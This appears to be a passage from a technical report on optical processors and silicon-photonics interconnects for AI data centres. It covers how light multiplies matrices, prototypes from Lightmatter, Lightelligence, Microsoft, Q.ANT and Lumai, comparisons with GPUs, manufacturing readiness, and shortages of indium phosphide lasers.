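Buyers sometimes choose worse value. Nvidia's H20, which it made for China under American export controls, offered about a third of the H100's peak performance per dollar. By Epoch AI's figures, customers spent about $18 billion on it between early 2024 and late 2025, because they could not legally buy the better chips. But the H20 ran Nvidia's existing software, which a new substrate would not, and its peak performance understates how useful it was for running models.

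A niche can work in the same way, because its buyers care about something other than the price of general computation. If anything overtakes silicon, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect it to start in a niche, much as ARM's processor designs became established in phones before they competed in laptops. Success depends on whether the company learns, by serving the niche, how to make the product it eventually wants to sell. Gallium arsenide became widely used in radio chips, but that did not bring back gallium arsenide computers.

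The claim about investors has held up least well. Epoch AI estimates that spending on AI chips rose from about $4 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025. At that rate, one percent of the market would be worth $2.4 billion a year, about as much as the larger loss in the Wright's law example. Spending on this scale also weakens another of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's objections, that a chip useful only for machine learning could not sell enough to bring its costs down.

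So the ladder argument remains strong against a general replacement for silicon that needs its own factories, but is much weaker against a specialised AI chip that a foundry can make on an existing line and that fits in an ordinary data centre. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agree that the specialised chip is the more likely route, but still consider it extremely unlikely by 2043.

They estimate a 20 percent chance that somebody invents a mass-manufacturable device that beats the transistor on both cost and energy by about 2035. If that happens, they give the device a 5 percent chance of being more than ten times better, which they regard as the minimum for displacing silicon quickly. They then give it a 30 percent chance of reaching scale within 5 to 15 years. The combined probability is 0.3 percent. The tenfold requirement lowers this figure the most, and a specialised chip might manage with less.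 If a threefold advantage were enough and had a 25 percent chance, the result would be 1.5 percent. That is five times their estimate but still low, mostly because they doubt that anyone will invent a better device in time.

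## Optical processors: laboratory results and first sales

An optical processor is the sort of specialised chip that seems to have the best chance against silicon, because it takes over one computationally demanding task, multiplying a matrix by a vector, and leaves the rest to ordinary electronics. This multiplication makes up most of the arithmetic in a neural network. Several companies have built processors that do it with light and run real AI models, and a few outside organisations are testing them. By late November 2026, none appeared to have reached volume production.

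### How light multiplies a matrix by a vector

A vector is a list of numbers and a matrix is a grid of them. In a neural network, the vector holds the inputs and the matrix holds the weights. Mythic's analogue chips add up the weighted inputs as electric currents, and an optical chip can do the same with the brightness of light. Suppose the rows of the matrix are (0.5, 0.25) and (1, 0.5), and the inputs are 0.8 and 0.4.

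1. Electronic circuits fetch the inputs from memory, and a digital-to-analogue converter turns each one into a voltage.
2. The voltages control two modulators, which let through 80 percent of one laser beam and 40 percent of another.
3. The chip splits each beam into two copies, one for each row of the matrix.
4. Each copy passes through another modulator, set to the matching weight. In the first row, the modulators pass 50 percent of the first beam and 25 percent of the second, which leaves 0.4 and 0.1.
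5. The two beams of a row fall on the same detector, whose current is proportional to the total light. The first row gives 0.5 and the second gives 1.0.
6. An analogue-to-digital converter turns the currents back into digital numbers.

Splitting a beam also dims it, but by a fixed factor, which the electronics can correct for at the end. The optical steps are fast. In one such processor, light crosses a multiplier with 64 inputs and 64 outputs in 150 trillionths of a second, according to Lightelligence's product page, *Photonic Arithmetic Computing Engine*.

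Many chips use a *Mach–Zehnder interferometer* as the modulator. It splits a beam in two, delays one half slightly and recombines them. If the halves arrive in step, all the light gets through, and if they are half a wave out of step, they cancel. The share of light that gets through is cos²(φ/2), where φ is the phase difference, so a weight of 0.25 needs a phase difference of 120 degrees.

Brightness cannot be negative, so an optical processor that uses it to represent weights needs some way to handle negative ones. One solution is to use separate modulators for the positive and negative weights and subtract the results. Another is to compute with the height of the light wave, which can be positive or negative. In that design, a mesh of interferometers repeatedly mixes the beams. Two meshes with a column of attenuators between them can represent any matrix, but each beam has to pass through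 many interferometers, and their errors add up.

### What stays electronic

Light is hard to store, so the weights and inputs are kept in ordinary electronic memory. Most optical processors also use electronics for the *nonlinear* steps. After each multiplication, a neural network applies a function such as setting negative numbers to zero, and without it many layers would be no more capable than one. These steps are hard to do with light because beams normally pass through each other unchanged, so one beam can't easily control another. MIT EECS's *Photonic processor could enable ultrafast AI computations with extreme energy efficiency* describes one exception, an MIT chip that performs all the key operations of a neural network optically.

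Every crossing between digital electronics and light takes energy. An array with *N* inputs and *N* outputs does *N*² multiplications for each vector but needs only *N* conversions on the way in and *N* on the way out. The weights need *N*² conversions, but the chip can reuse them for a batch of *B* vectors before loading new ones. The energy per multiplication is therefore roughly

*E* = *E*ₗ + (*E*ᵢ + *E*ₒ)/*N* + *E*ᵥᵥ/*B*

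where *E*ₗ is the energy of the light, *E*ᵢ and *E*ₒ are the energies of one input and one output conversion, and *E*ᵥᵥ is the energy of setting one weight. If an input and an output conversion together took 10 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), they would add 2.5 picojoules to each multiplication in a 4 × 4 array but only 0.08 in a 128 × 128 array.

Results so far suggest that optical processors are more efficient on larger workloads. *LightMat-HP* (2026) describes a combined optical and electronic system whose efficiency rose about 32-fold, from 1.23 to 39.14 billion operations per second per watt, as the matrix grew from 16 × 16 to 1,024 × 1,024. Even then, the converters and digital logic accounted for most of the overhead. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites a modelling study in which running language models on optical hardware saved energy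 mainly when the models and batches were large.

Large models don't fit on the chip. The biggest processor described below holds about 65,000 weights at once. To run a language model with 8 billion weights, it would have to load new weights about 120,000 times for each pass through the model.

Higher precision also requires more light and energy. Photons arrive at random, so any measurement of brightness contains noise, which shrinks relative to the signal only as the square root of the number of photons. If this is the main source of noise, each additional bit of precision requires halving the relative noise, which takes four times as much light, so going from 4 bits to 8 takes 256 times as much. Converters also use more energy at higher precision. The move in AI to less precise numbers, sometimes with only 4 bits, has reduced this problem.

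### From Goodman's lenses to a million components

In 1978, Joseph Goodman and two colleagues at Stanford University described an optical multiplier made from a row of light sources, a partly transparent mask that held the matrix, and a row of detectors. Lenses spread the light from each source over the mask and then gathered it onto the detectors. The researchers intended the device for Fourier transforms, which break a signal down into its frequencies.

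In 2017, a group at MIT led by Yichen Shen and Nicholas Harris used light to multiply matrices on a silicon chip. The chip contained 56 interferometers and handled 4 × 4 matrices. It identified spoken vowels correctly 77 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for an ordinary computer running the same neural network. Separate equipment set the matrix, and a computer simulated the nonlinear step. Shen later founded Lightelligence, and Harris founded Lightmatter.

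Both companies published descriptions of much larger processors in *Nature* in April 2025. Lightmatter's has four optical cores that each multiply vectors by a 128 × 128 matrix. According to Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer*, the package combines six chips with 50 billion transistors and about a million optical components. It performs 65.5 trillion operations a second and uses 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of light. At that speed, each core computes 500 million matrix-vector products a second, and most of the time for each product is spent in the electronics rather than the optics.

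Lightmatter keeps enough precision by giving each block of numbers a common scale. For instance, dividing 0.002, 0.004 and 0.008 by the largest gives 0.25, 0.5 and 1, which use more of the converters' limited range. The sum of 128 products can still vary so widely that the output converter loses small differences, so the chip amplifies the signal before converting it, and the software divides by the same factor afterwards. Amplifying eightfold recovers three bits, but any result that is already large then exceeds the converter's range.

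The method worked well enough to run standard networks without retraining them. The processor ran the image classifier ResNet, the language model BERT and a program that plays Atari games. *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing* (Liu, Hua and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on a widely used set of small images, the processor's accuracy with one version of ResNet was 97.8 percent of what 32-bit arithmetic achieves. Liu, Hua and colleagues work for Lightelligence, which competes with the processor's maker, so they have little reason to exaggerate its results, but they have an interest in the field looking strong.

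Lightelligence's processor, PACE, has one 64 × 64 multiplier with more than 16,000 optical components. It is accurate to 7.61 bits on average and completes a multiplication in 3 billionths of a second. The company tested it on *Ising problems*, which involve choosing one of two values for each of many variables. Each pair of variables should either match or differ, and the aim is to find the combination of values that best meets these conditions. Many scheduling problems can take this form.

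Liu and colleagues report that PACE solved these problems about a hundred times faster than commercial graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work. The task suited PACE unusually well. The method repeatedly multiplies by the same matrix, and each step needs the previous answer. A GPU is fast because it does many multiplications at once, so most of it sits idle during a single small matrix multiplication. Random noise, normally a defect, also helps the search escape from poor solutions. The result is weak evidence about PACE's speed on large neural networks, which give a GPU plenty to do in parallel.

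Microsoft's machine is much smaller. Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues (2025), in *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization*, describe 16 tiny light-emitting diodes, a panel of pixels that stores 256 weights at 9-bit precision, and 16 detectors. The design is close to Goodman's. The one major addition is a set of analogue circuits that apply the nonlinear function and send the result straight back to the diodes, so the signal goes around the loop without digital conversion. Each trip takes about 20 billionths of a second. The network settles on an answer after around nine trips, and this settling also suppresses noise.

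The machine classified handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, fitted curves, reconstructed a medical image and solved a problem in settling bank transactions. In the classification tasks, its labels matched those of a digital simulation 99.8 percent of the time. But it relied heavily on ordinary digital layers. The layer that compressed each picture to 16 numbers had 12,544 weights, about 50 times as many as the optical part. The group reached 4,096 optical weights by running 16 small networks in turn. Its largest example, a brain scan with more than 200,000 variables, ran on the simulation.

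The laboratory devices described in 2026 papers are also small. *LightIN* describes a chip that multiplies 4 × 4 matrices at 1.92 trillion operations a second with about 6 bits of precision. *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* (Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2026) describes a processor with nine inputs and three outputs, fitted into a standard rack unit and connected to PyTorch, the software most AI researchers use. *On-chip 1 TOPS Hyperdimensional Photonic Tensor Core* (2026) reports a trillion operations a second and notes that it is still hard to build optical networks that hold as many weights as current models need. The British company Lumai says its server ran a language model with 70 billion weights, which would be by far the strongest result of 2026 if independent tests confirm it.

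### Comparison with GPUs

Efficiency figures for optical chips depend heavily on which parts of the system they include. *Memory in Integrated Photonic Neural Networks* (2026) gives 160 trillion operations per second per watt for the research chip Taichi, a figure that covers only the chip itself. The figure for PACE covers the packaged processor and is 4.21 trillion without its laser and 2.38 trillion with it. The laser therefore uses more than 40 percent of the total power.

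The table compares the three processors from 2025 with Nvidia's B200, a recent GPU. The B200 figures are Nvidia's ratings at full power, without the speed-up available when many weights are zero.

| Processor | Matrix size | Precision | Trillion operations per second | The same per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightmatter | Four of 128 × 128 | 16-bit block format | 65.5 | 0.82 |
| B200 | Any | 16-bit | about 2,250 | about 2.3 |
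| Lightelligence PACE | 64 × 64 | 7.6 bits | about 8 | 2.4 |
| B200 | Any | 8-bit | about 4,500 | about 4.5 |
| Microsoft | 16 × 16 | 9 bits | about 0.03 | 500 (projected) |

Lightmatter's 0.82 is its speed divided by 79.6 watts, the sum of 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of optical power. Lasers turn only part of their electricity into light. If the 78 watts don't include the laser's electricity and the laser is 10 percent efficient, the figure drops to about 0.7. PACE's speed assumes that it starts a new multiplication every billionth of a second, which its clock allows. Its speed on Ising problems is about a third of that, because each step has to wait for the previous one. Microsoft's speed is calculated from 256 multiplications and about as many additions every 20 billionths of a second.

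At similar precision, the GPU does roughly two to three times as many operations per watt as either commercial design. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the optical chips because their electronic parts use older manufacturing processes (12 nm for Lightmatter and 28 nm for PACE) and would improve with newer ones. It also favors them in one way, because the B200's power rating includes its large working memory. None of the power figures include the host computer.

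Microsoft's projected 500 trillion operations per second per watt would make its optical computer over a hundred times as efficient as a GPU, but the projection is for a machine that nobody has built. To reach that figure, the present machine would need far more light sources and detectors, and much tighter integration of the optics with the analogue circuits.

Optical chips also need a lot of area. Each Lightmatter core measures 14 by 24.96 mm, or about 3.5 cm², according to Physics World. The four cores together do around 5 trillion operations a second per cm², while Nvidia's older H100 does more than 120 trillion at 16-bit precision. The wavelength of light limits how small the components can be, so a newer manufacturing process doesn't help much. Chips made with an older process cost less per cm², which makes up for some of the difference. The Lightmatter team thinks a single chip could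 hold a 512 × 512 array.

Better optical processors alone would have a limited effect on the energy use of a whole AI system. Lightmatter says memory and data movement now use at least as much energy as computation. If computation accounts for half of the energy, eliminating that half would only halve the total. The company has turned to optical links for moving data between chips and presents its processor as research for the future.

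### Processors that outside users can test

Q.ANT, a company in Stuttgart, has gone furthest in putting optical processors into other organisations' computers. Its chips guide light through a thin film of lithium niobate, a crystal whose optical properties change quickly with voltage. The chips come on a standard card that plugs into a server. The Leibniz Supercomputing Centre near Munich installed the first generation, then added the second in March 2026.

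Q.ANT's *Higher Performance, Less Energy* (2026) reports that in tests at the centre, the second generation multiplied matrices more than 50 times faster than the first, ran a ResNet classifier 25 times faster and used a sixth of the energy on typical workloads. These figures only compare Q.ANT's processors with each other. If the first generation was slow enough, the second could still be slower than a GPU.

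The company then showed a wider range of tasks. At a conference in June, its hardware ran an image-generating model and a model that predicts time series (Q.ANT, 2026). In November, the company replaced one demanding part of a language model with an optical Fourier transform, the operation Goodman had in mind in 1978, while an AMD GPU worked alongside. According to the Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-модель запустили на оптическом процессоре* (2026), Q.ANT gave no figures comparing its speed or energy use with ordinary hardware. The demonstration therefore shows that the method works, but not that it saves time or energy.

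Q.ANT's energy claims became smaller during 2026, though they don't all measure the same thing. In March it said optical computing could cut the power per workload by up to 90 times. In June it gave a target of 30 times for matrix operations, counting only the optical circuit. In late November its founder, Michael Förtsch, cited a saving of four to five times for optical processors working with ordinary ones. That figure comes from a simulation, and he said Q.ANT had not yet shown it on real hardware, according to another iXBT article, *Фотонный процессор Q.ANT начал пилотную работу в облаке провайдера* (2026). The last two figures could both be right, because a thirtyfold saving on 80 percent of a system's energy, with no saving on the rest, would cut the total by a factor of 4.4.

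The same article describes a pilot at the cloud provider IONOS, where more than 30 engineering teams are developing models for Q.ANT's processors. The pilot should provide evidence about reliability, which a few days at a trade fair cannot. Q.ANT says its processors accept existing C++ and Python code, though models written purely for GPUs need adapting.

Förtsch also said Q.ANT was ready to take an order for 100,000 processors, though he was less sure that its suppliers could deliver that many. The chips use a 90 nm process, which many older factories already run, so there may be spare capacity. But commercial systems with the latest chips are due only in the second half of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Фотонные сопроцессоры Q.ANT NPU Gen 2+ ускорят работу ИИ*.

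Lumai, a spin-off from the University of Oxford, sends light through open space instead of along channels in a chip, so it can spread the beams in three dimensions. In April 2026, Lumai (2026) announced a server called Iris Nova and offered it to data-centre operators and research institutions for evaluation. The server combines an optical multiplier with digital chips and runs versions of Meta's Llama language model with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. Lumai claims energy savings of up to 90 percent. ServerNews' *Lumai анонсировала «оптические» ИИ-серверы Iris с фотонными ускорителями инференса* noted that the company had not disclosed the technical details of its processor.

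To save 90 percent of the energy, the whole server, including its memory, converters and optics, would have to use no more than a tenth of what a conventional server uses. That seems very difficult if memory and data movement take half of the energy, as Lightmatter suggests. The saving is more plausible when a language model is reading a prompt, one of the uses Lumai recommends, because the model processes many words together and can load each weight once and use it many times.

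Lumai's energy figures still come only from the company, but ARIA, a British government research agency, may provide an independent check. In November Lumai (2026) announced that ARIA would install the company's servers in a laboratory that tests new AI hardware in a commercial data centre. David Lewis, ARIA's chief science and technology officer, called the technology the most mature optical platform the agency had evaluated and said the laboratory would test its potential openly and independently.

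Neither Q.ANT nor Lumai appears to have published how many processors it has shipped. The known installations suggest the numbers are small, and it is unclear how many were ordinary sales at prices that covered costs. All the AI demonstrations used models that had already been trained. Training usually needs more precision than running a model, so even a successful product might at first only run trained models.

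### Manufacturing readiness

None of these developers seems to have published an MRL rating, so the levels below are estimates from public evidence.

| Processor | Estimated MRL | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 3–4 | A laboratory machine made from consumer-grade parts; the integrated version does not exist |
| Lightmatter | 5–6 | Packaged chips run in a rack of servers, but the company is not preparing them for sale |
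| Lightelligence PACE | 5–6 | A packaged prototype, with manufacturing and packaging still immature |
| Lumai | 6 | A complete server is available for evaluation, with no public evidence about production |
| Q.ANT | 7 | A second generation runs at outside sites, but the supply chain is unproven |

Q.ANT is the hardest to place on the MRL scale. In 2025 it opened a pilot line for its chips at a research institute in Stuttgart, which is one of the requirements for MRL 8. But that level also requires a stable supply chain, and Förtsch's doubts about his suppliers suggest that Q.ANT doesn't have one yet. The chip may be at level 8 while the complete processor is at 7.

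Lightelligence's PACE processor shows how long a company can stay in the middle of the scale. The company presented its first prototype, Comet, in 2019 and PACE in 2021, according to *Lightelligence Puts New Chip Through Its Paces* in Optics & Photonics News. *Nature* published the full results in 2025. Lightelligence has since launched a successor, PACE2, and said in the same announcement that larger optical chips are hard to build because manufacturing is immature and advanced packaging is in short supply.

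### Why optical processors are hard to manufacture

The light source is the first difficulty. Silicon emits light poorly, so the maker has to buy separate lasers made from other materials or bond those materials to the chip. Lasers also wear out, particularly when hot, and a failed laser can stop every calculation that depends on it. Data centre operators would want spare lasers or ones that a technician can replace.

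If the laser is outside the package, an optical fibre has to bring in the light. A photograph in Science News' *New computer chips do math with light* shows such a fibre running to the centre of Lightelligence's processor. The light-carrying core of a typical fibre is about 9 micrometres wide, while a silicon waveguide is about half a micrometre wide. The maker has to align the two to within about a micrometre, then fix the fibre so that it stays aligned through years of heating and cooling. An electrical contact tolerates much larger errors. Lumai's open-space design needs fewer of these connections, but its lenses and light sources must stay aligned.

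Temperature also affects the calculation. The ring-shaped silicon filters that many compact designs use as modulators shift in wavelength by nearly a tenth of a nanometre per degree, and a nearby GPU can change the temperature by tens of degrees. Lightmatter had to use dedicated circuits to stabilise each of the roughly one million optical elements in its processor. The stabilisation takes little power, since the whole processor uses 78 watts, or less than a ten-thousandth of a watt per element. PACE controls its temperature with a cooler, and its design is less sensitive to temperature because it doesn't rely on the exact phase of the light.

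Even at a constant temperature, no two components are quite identical. PACE corrects for this with stored tables that list the voltage needed for each number. Filling in those tables requires measuring every chip, possibly again as its parts age. Microsoft's group instead built a detailed simulation of its machine and trained the networks in it.

Calibration can correct small errors in a component, but it can't repair one that has failed. If Lightmatter's million components are spread evenly over its four cores, at least half of the cores would have no failed components only if each component's chance of failing were below 1 in 360,000. Larger cores are also more likely to contain a fatal manufacturing defect. At 0.1 fatal defects per cm², about 70 percent of 3.5 cm² cores would work, but at 1 per cm² only 3 percent would.

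Testing is slow for a related reason. A factory tests ordinary chips by touching metal pads with probes, often while the chips are still on the wafer. An optical chip also needs light to enter and leave at the right places, so the tester must align fibres with each chip. *LightIN* describes a framework developed to test and adjust a chip with just over 160 components and no built-in light sensors. A maker that can't test its chips thoroughly before packaging them will attach lasers, fibres and control chips to some that don't work, and then have to throw all of those parts away.

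## Optical links between chips: the part that reached volume production

Optical processors are still in trials, but factories already make millions of optical chips a year. Nearly all of these chips carry data, while transistors do the arithmetic. Their makers use *silicon photonics*, a set of methods for producing *photonic integrated circuits* (chips that guide, modulate and detect light) with silicon factory equipment. Most go into *optical interconnects*, links that carry data between chips or machines as light.

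### Why links came before processors

In an optical link, a modulator at one end varies the brightness of a laser beam to represent the data, and a detector at the other end turns the light back into an electrical signal. A device that can both send and receive these optical signals is a *transceiver*.

Detection is much easier in a link than in an optical processor. The fastest links in current data centres use four levels of brightness, so each pulse carries two bits. A processor that works to 8-bit precision has to distinguish 256 levels. Where photon noise sets the limit, the six extra bits require 4⁶, or about 4,000, times as much light. A link can also send check bits with the data, which the receiver uses to correct most errors. An analogue sum has no check bits, so any error stays in the result.

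Optical links also need fewer parts than optical processors. Shekhar, Bogaerts and colleagues (2023, *Roadmapping the Next Generation of Silicon Photonics*) associate the first commercially successful transceivers with chips of 10 to 500 optical components, compared with about a million in Lightmatter's processor. They also point out that photons don't interact with each other, which makes light good at carrying information but hard to compute with.

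A data centre can replace a copper cable with an optical link without rewriting any programs, because the same bits come out at the far end. Lightmatter's chief executive, Nick Harris, used this as a selling point for his company's interconnect, saying that programs written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, would run on it unchanged (TBPN Digest, *Light Matter's Nick Harris*, 2025).

Telecoms companies had also paid for much of the early development. Copper wire loses more of the signal as distance and data rate increase, so fibre had little competition over long distances and its buyers could accept expensive parts. As those parts became cheaper, optical links replaced copper over shorter and shorter distances. Optics therefore had the early sales that, in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's ladder argument, a new kind of processor would lack. A speaker from the component maker Coherent told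 a conference that over two decades the price per gigabit per second fell 60-fold and the energy per bit 40-fold (IO+, *AI is photonics’ killer app. Can chipmakers keep up?*, 2026). The price therefore fell by about 18 percent a year.

### From the first waveguides to co-packaged optics

In 1985 the only optical chips that could connect to fibre were made of semiconductors more exotic than silicon. Richard Soref, a physicist, had read in a textbook that silicon is fairly transparent at the wavelengths telecoms networks use. In Gazettabyte's *Silicon photonics luminaries series*, he recalls wondering whether silicon might work as well or better, since it would give optics access to the chip industry's factories. Shekhar and colleagues date the first silicon photonic circuits to 1985.

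A British company, Bookham, began trying to commercialise silicon photonics in 1989, at first for sensors. Silicon attenuators, which reduce the power of the light in a fibre network, were on the market by the late 1990s, according to *Silicon Photonics* (2008). Sending data requires a fast modulator, and in 2004 Intel demonstrated the first silicon modulator to reach a gigabit per second. In 2007 the Californian company Luxtera launched a cable with silicon transceivers in its ends, and by 2016 Intel was shipping 100-gigabit transceivers in volume.

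These transceivers are modules that plug into the front of a network switch, the machine that routes data between computers. The electrical signal must still cross 15 to 30 cm of copper between the module and the switch chip, as Tom's Hardware's *Inside the indium phosphide squeeze and the optical boom* explains. *Co-packaged optics* removes most of that copper by putting the optical parts in the same package as the chip they connect. Intel demonstrated a co-packaged switch in 2020, and Nvidia announced full production of one in August 2026.

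| End event | Year | Years since the first silicon photonic circuits (1985) | Years since the first gigabit modulator (2004) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sales of a silicon optical component | Late 1990s | about 13 | Not applicable |
| First commercial transceiver | 2007 | 22 | 3 |
| Volume production of transceivers | 2016 | 31 | 12 |
| Full production of a co-packaged switch | 2026 | 41 | 22 |
| Half of all transceivers use silicon photonics | 2026–27 (forecast) | 41–42 | 22–23 |

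The last row comes from a forecast by the market analysts LightCounting, who expect the share of transceivers with silicon photonic modulators to rise from 43 percent in 2025 to 76 percent in 2030. If the share rises steadily, it will pass 50 percent in late 2026 or early 2027.

The 2004 modulator is the best candidate for a data link's laboratory demonstration, because a waveguide alone can't send data. Volume production followed 12 years later, close to the 12.5-year median for changes to silicon chips when measured from a late prototype. Co-packaged optics took about six years from Intel's demonstration to Nvidia's full production. The industry already made the lasers, photonic chips and switches, and mainly had to learn how to put them together.

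Some of the delay came from a shortage of buyers. The European chipmaker STMicroelectronics (ST) licensed Luxtera's technology and spent four years bringing it to market. Gazettabyte's *ST makes its first PSM4 optical engine deliveries* reports that ST was running a 300 mm wafer production line in Crolles, France, and that one of its managers expected the market to take off in 2016. Demand didn't grow enough for ST, so it put the technology aside. It returned to it only around 2023, its head of strategy said at the conference that IO+ covered.

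### Production in 2026

ST's second attempt went faster. The company announced the new process in February 2025 and said in March 2026 that it was entering high-volume production on 300 mm wafers for large cloud companies. Amazon's cloud division is the lead customer. ST plans to more than quadruple its output by 2027 and expand again in 2028, and says customers have reserved the capacity under long-term commitments.

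Nvidia sent its first Spectrum-X co-packaged switches to selected partners around June, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, TSMC start shipping next-gen CPO switches for AI data centers*. Full production followed in August, with the cloud companies CoreWeave, Lambda and Oracle as the first customers, according to 世界新聞網's *Nvidia乙太網路交換器量產 開啟AI矽光時代*. The largest model has 512 ports that each carry 800 gigabits per second, for a total of 409.6 terabits per second. Telecompaper's *Nvidia and Broadcom ramp up CPO switch production* reports that Broadcom was still making only limited shipments of its own co-packaged switch in July.

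The best evidence that these switches work outside a laboratory comes from Lambda. On 16 November it announced that its data centre in Quebec was using Nvidia's co-packaged switches to connect more than 10,000 GPUs. The two companies call it the first large-scale deployment to run production AI work (Rojas, 2026, *Lambda connects 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs with NVIDIA photonics switches*). Each switch has 144 ports. If each GPU uses one port and the network has two layers, about 210 switches would be enough, with some 30,000 ports between them. That would be a small production run by the standards of the chip industry.

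Tower Semiconductor, an Israeli foundry, is making optical chips with built-in lasers. Semiconductor Today's *NewPhotonics and Tower begin high-volume shipments of laser-integrated, serviceable optical engine PICs* reported in September that Tower and the chip designer NewPhotonics were shipping chips for links of 800 gigabits to 1.6 terabits per second. They plan to ship a 6.4-terabit version in volume in the first half of 2027.

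Intel claims to have the only high-volume factory that can supply silicon photonics with indium phosphide, the usual laser material, on 12-inch (300 mm) wafers (Hsiao, 2026, *Intel says it is the only high-volume fab for 12-inch InP*). Tower also ships chips with built-in lasers, so Intel's claim probably depends on the wafer size.

Samsung is entering the market later. According to the Bulgarian newspaper Banker, Samsung's foundry is ready to make chips for plug-in transceivers. The company plans to mount optical parts next to switch chips in 2027, introduce a finer bonding method in 2028, and offer a complete co-packaging service in 2029.

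"High volume" has no fixed meaning in these announcements, and the companies haven't published their yields or the number of units shipped. But long-term orders and working installations are much stronger evidence than a prototype. Plug-in silicon photonic transceivers are probably at MRL 10, and co-packaged switches at about MRL 9. Co-packaged optics will take time to displace plug-in optics. LightCounting expects sales of plug-in optics to grow from $15.5 billion in 2025 to over $34 billion in 2030, and sales of co-packaged optics to reach a little more than $9 billion in 2030.

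### What limits supply

The laser is the scarcest part. Nearly every silicon photonic link depends on an indium phosphide laser, because silicon loses as heat most of the energy that indium phosphide emits as light.

The companies that make these lasers can't keep up with demand. Lumentum is one of the two leading suppliers, and its chief executive, Michael Hurlston, said in October 2026 that its products were sold out until early 2029, according to Asianet Newsable's *LITE, COHR, AAOI, POET Rise Overnight*. The company expects about 70 percent of the demand for some products to be unmet at the end of 2027, and about 30 percent for others at the end of 2028, according to 世界新聞網's *AI光通訊缺貨看不到盡頭 Lumentum產能訂滿至2029年初*.

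Most indium phosphide wafers are only two to four inches across, because large crystals with few defects are hard to grow. A 12-inch silicon wafer has 16 times the area of a 3-inch one, so a silicon factory gets far more chips from each wafer. Tom's Hardware reports that Sumitomo Electric and AXT make almost 80 percent of raw indium phosphide wafers. AXT makes most of its share in China, which requires export licences. China also refines around 70 percent of the world's indium. Indium is a by-product of zinc production, so a higher indium price does little to increase the supply.

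Packaging is another constraint. According to TrendForce analysts, as summarised by Telecompaper, co-packaged switches could be limited by the yield of the optical parts, silicon photonics capacity and advanced packaging. Co-packaging saves lasers because one strong laser can feed several channels. 莊's *光通訊成AI新瓶頸！* reports Nvidia's claim that its switches need a quarter as many lasers per port. But the stronger lasers are harder to make, and the number of ports is growing quickly.

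Hurlston says new manufacturing capacity takes three to five years to build. SMART Photonics, a Dutch indium phosphide foundry, expects to complete the building for a 6-inch wafer factory in Eindhoven in 2027 and deliver the first customer batches in 2028. A company that already has a factory can move faster. Lumentum increased the capacity of its main plant near Tokyo twelvefold in two years. Coherent (2026), the other leading supplier, is expanding 6-inch production at sites in Sweden, Switzerland and Texas. A 6-inch wafer has four times the area of the 3-inch wafers Coherent used before, and 莊 reports that the yield is already better.

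In April 2026, LightCounting expected the transceiver shortage to ease by the end of the year, which now looks too optimistic. Suppliers benefit from making their products sound scarce, but their customers are acting as if the shortage is real. Nvidia, for example, invested $2 billion each in Lumentum and Coherent in return for future capacity.

### Why Lightmatter put links first

Lightmatter began in 2017 as an optical processor company. Optics & Photonics News' *Accelerating AI with Photonic Chips* (2021), an interview with Harris, centred on the processor, and the interviewer introduced Passage, the company's interconnect, as "another market". In October 2024 the company raised $400 million to make its photonic chips and install them in partners' data centres. Harris said Lightmatter had "booked very large deals" but declined to name the customers, according to The Star's *Photonic startup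 Lightmatter raises $400 million amid AI datacenter boom* (2024).

When Lightmatter published its processor in 2025, it began the announcement by saying today's problem was connecting millions of chips. Lightwave's *Lightmatter’s Harris on electrical bottlenecks for scaling AI with optics* lists the company's current priorities as interconnects, lasers "and eventually compute itself".

To sell a processor, Lightmatter would have to beat Nvidia on price and persuade customers to move their programs to it. But it can sell an interconnect to people who already use Nvidia's chips, and even work with Nvidia. In *Scale Up Is a Problem Made for Photonics*, Harris describes a plan to combine Passage with NVLink Fusion, Nvidia's scheme for connecting other companies' chips through its fast links.

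Harris also makes the technical argument that the next thousandfold gain in AI performance will come from interconnects rather than computation, though he sells interconnects, so the claim calls for some caution. TBPN Digest describes Passage's 114 trillion bits per second as roughly 100 times the 1.6 trillion now common in data centres, but the ratio is about 71. The 1.6 trillion figure also appears to be for a single transceiver, while the 114 trillion is the total for a whole package.

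PsiQuantum, which is trying to build a quantum computer that uses light, has made a similar move. *PsiQuantum turns its photonics know-how into an optical switch* (Downing, 2026) describes the company's laboratory prototype of a switch for AI data centres. The prototype has eight ports, while Google's existing switches, which steer light with mirrors, have 136.

### What optical links add to AI systems

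Optical links let more GPUs work together on one model, and they use less energy per bit. A plug-in module that uses 30 watts to carry 1.6 trillion bits per second spends about 19 picojoules per bit. Nvidia says its co-packaged switch uses a fifth of the power per port, which would bring this below 4 picojoules. 莊 gives another Nvidia figure, a 3.5-fold improvement, which would bring it to a little over 5. Harris reports in *Reinventing the Physical Layer* that Lightmatter claims 2 picojoules per bit for Passage. All of these are the makers' own figures.

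The effect on a whole data centre is smaller. Suppose each GPU uses 1,500 watts and its share of the optical network uses another 100. Cutting the network's power to a fifth saves 80 watts out of 1,600, or 5 percent.

Faster links can matter more by reducing the time GPUs spend waiting for data. If a training run spends 70 percent of its time computing and 30 percent waiting, halving the wait shortens the run by 15 percent, so the same GPUs do about 18 percent more work in the same time. Removing the wait would give 43 percent more. Better reliability also helps, because a failed link can interrupt a job running on thousands of GPUs. Nvidia claims a tenfold improvement in network resilience, which Lambda's installation should eventually test.

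A GPU uses the same energy for a multiplication whether its data arrive through copper or optical fiber. Once faster links have eliminated the time it spends waiting for data from other chips, any further gain has to come from the processor, the memory or the software.

### Whether optical processors will benefit

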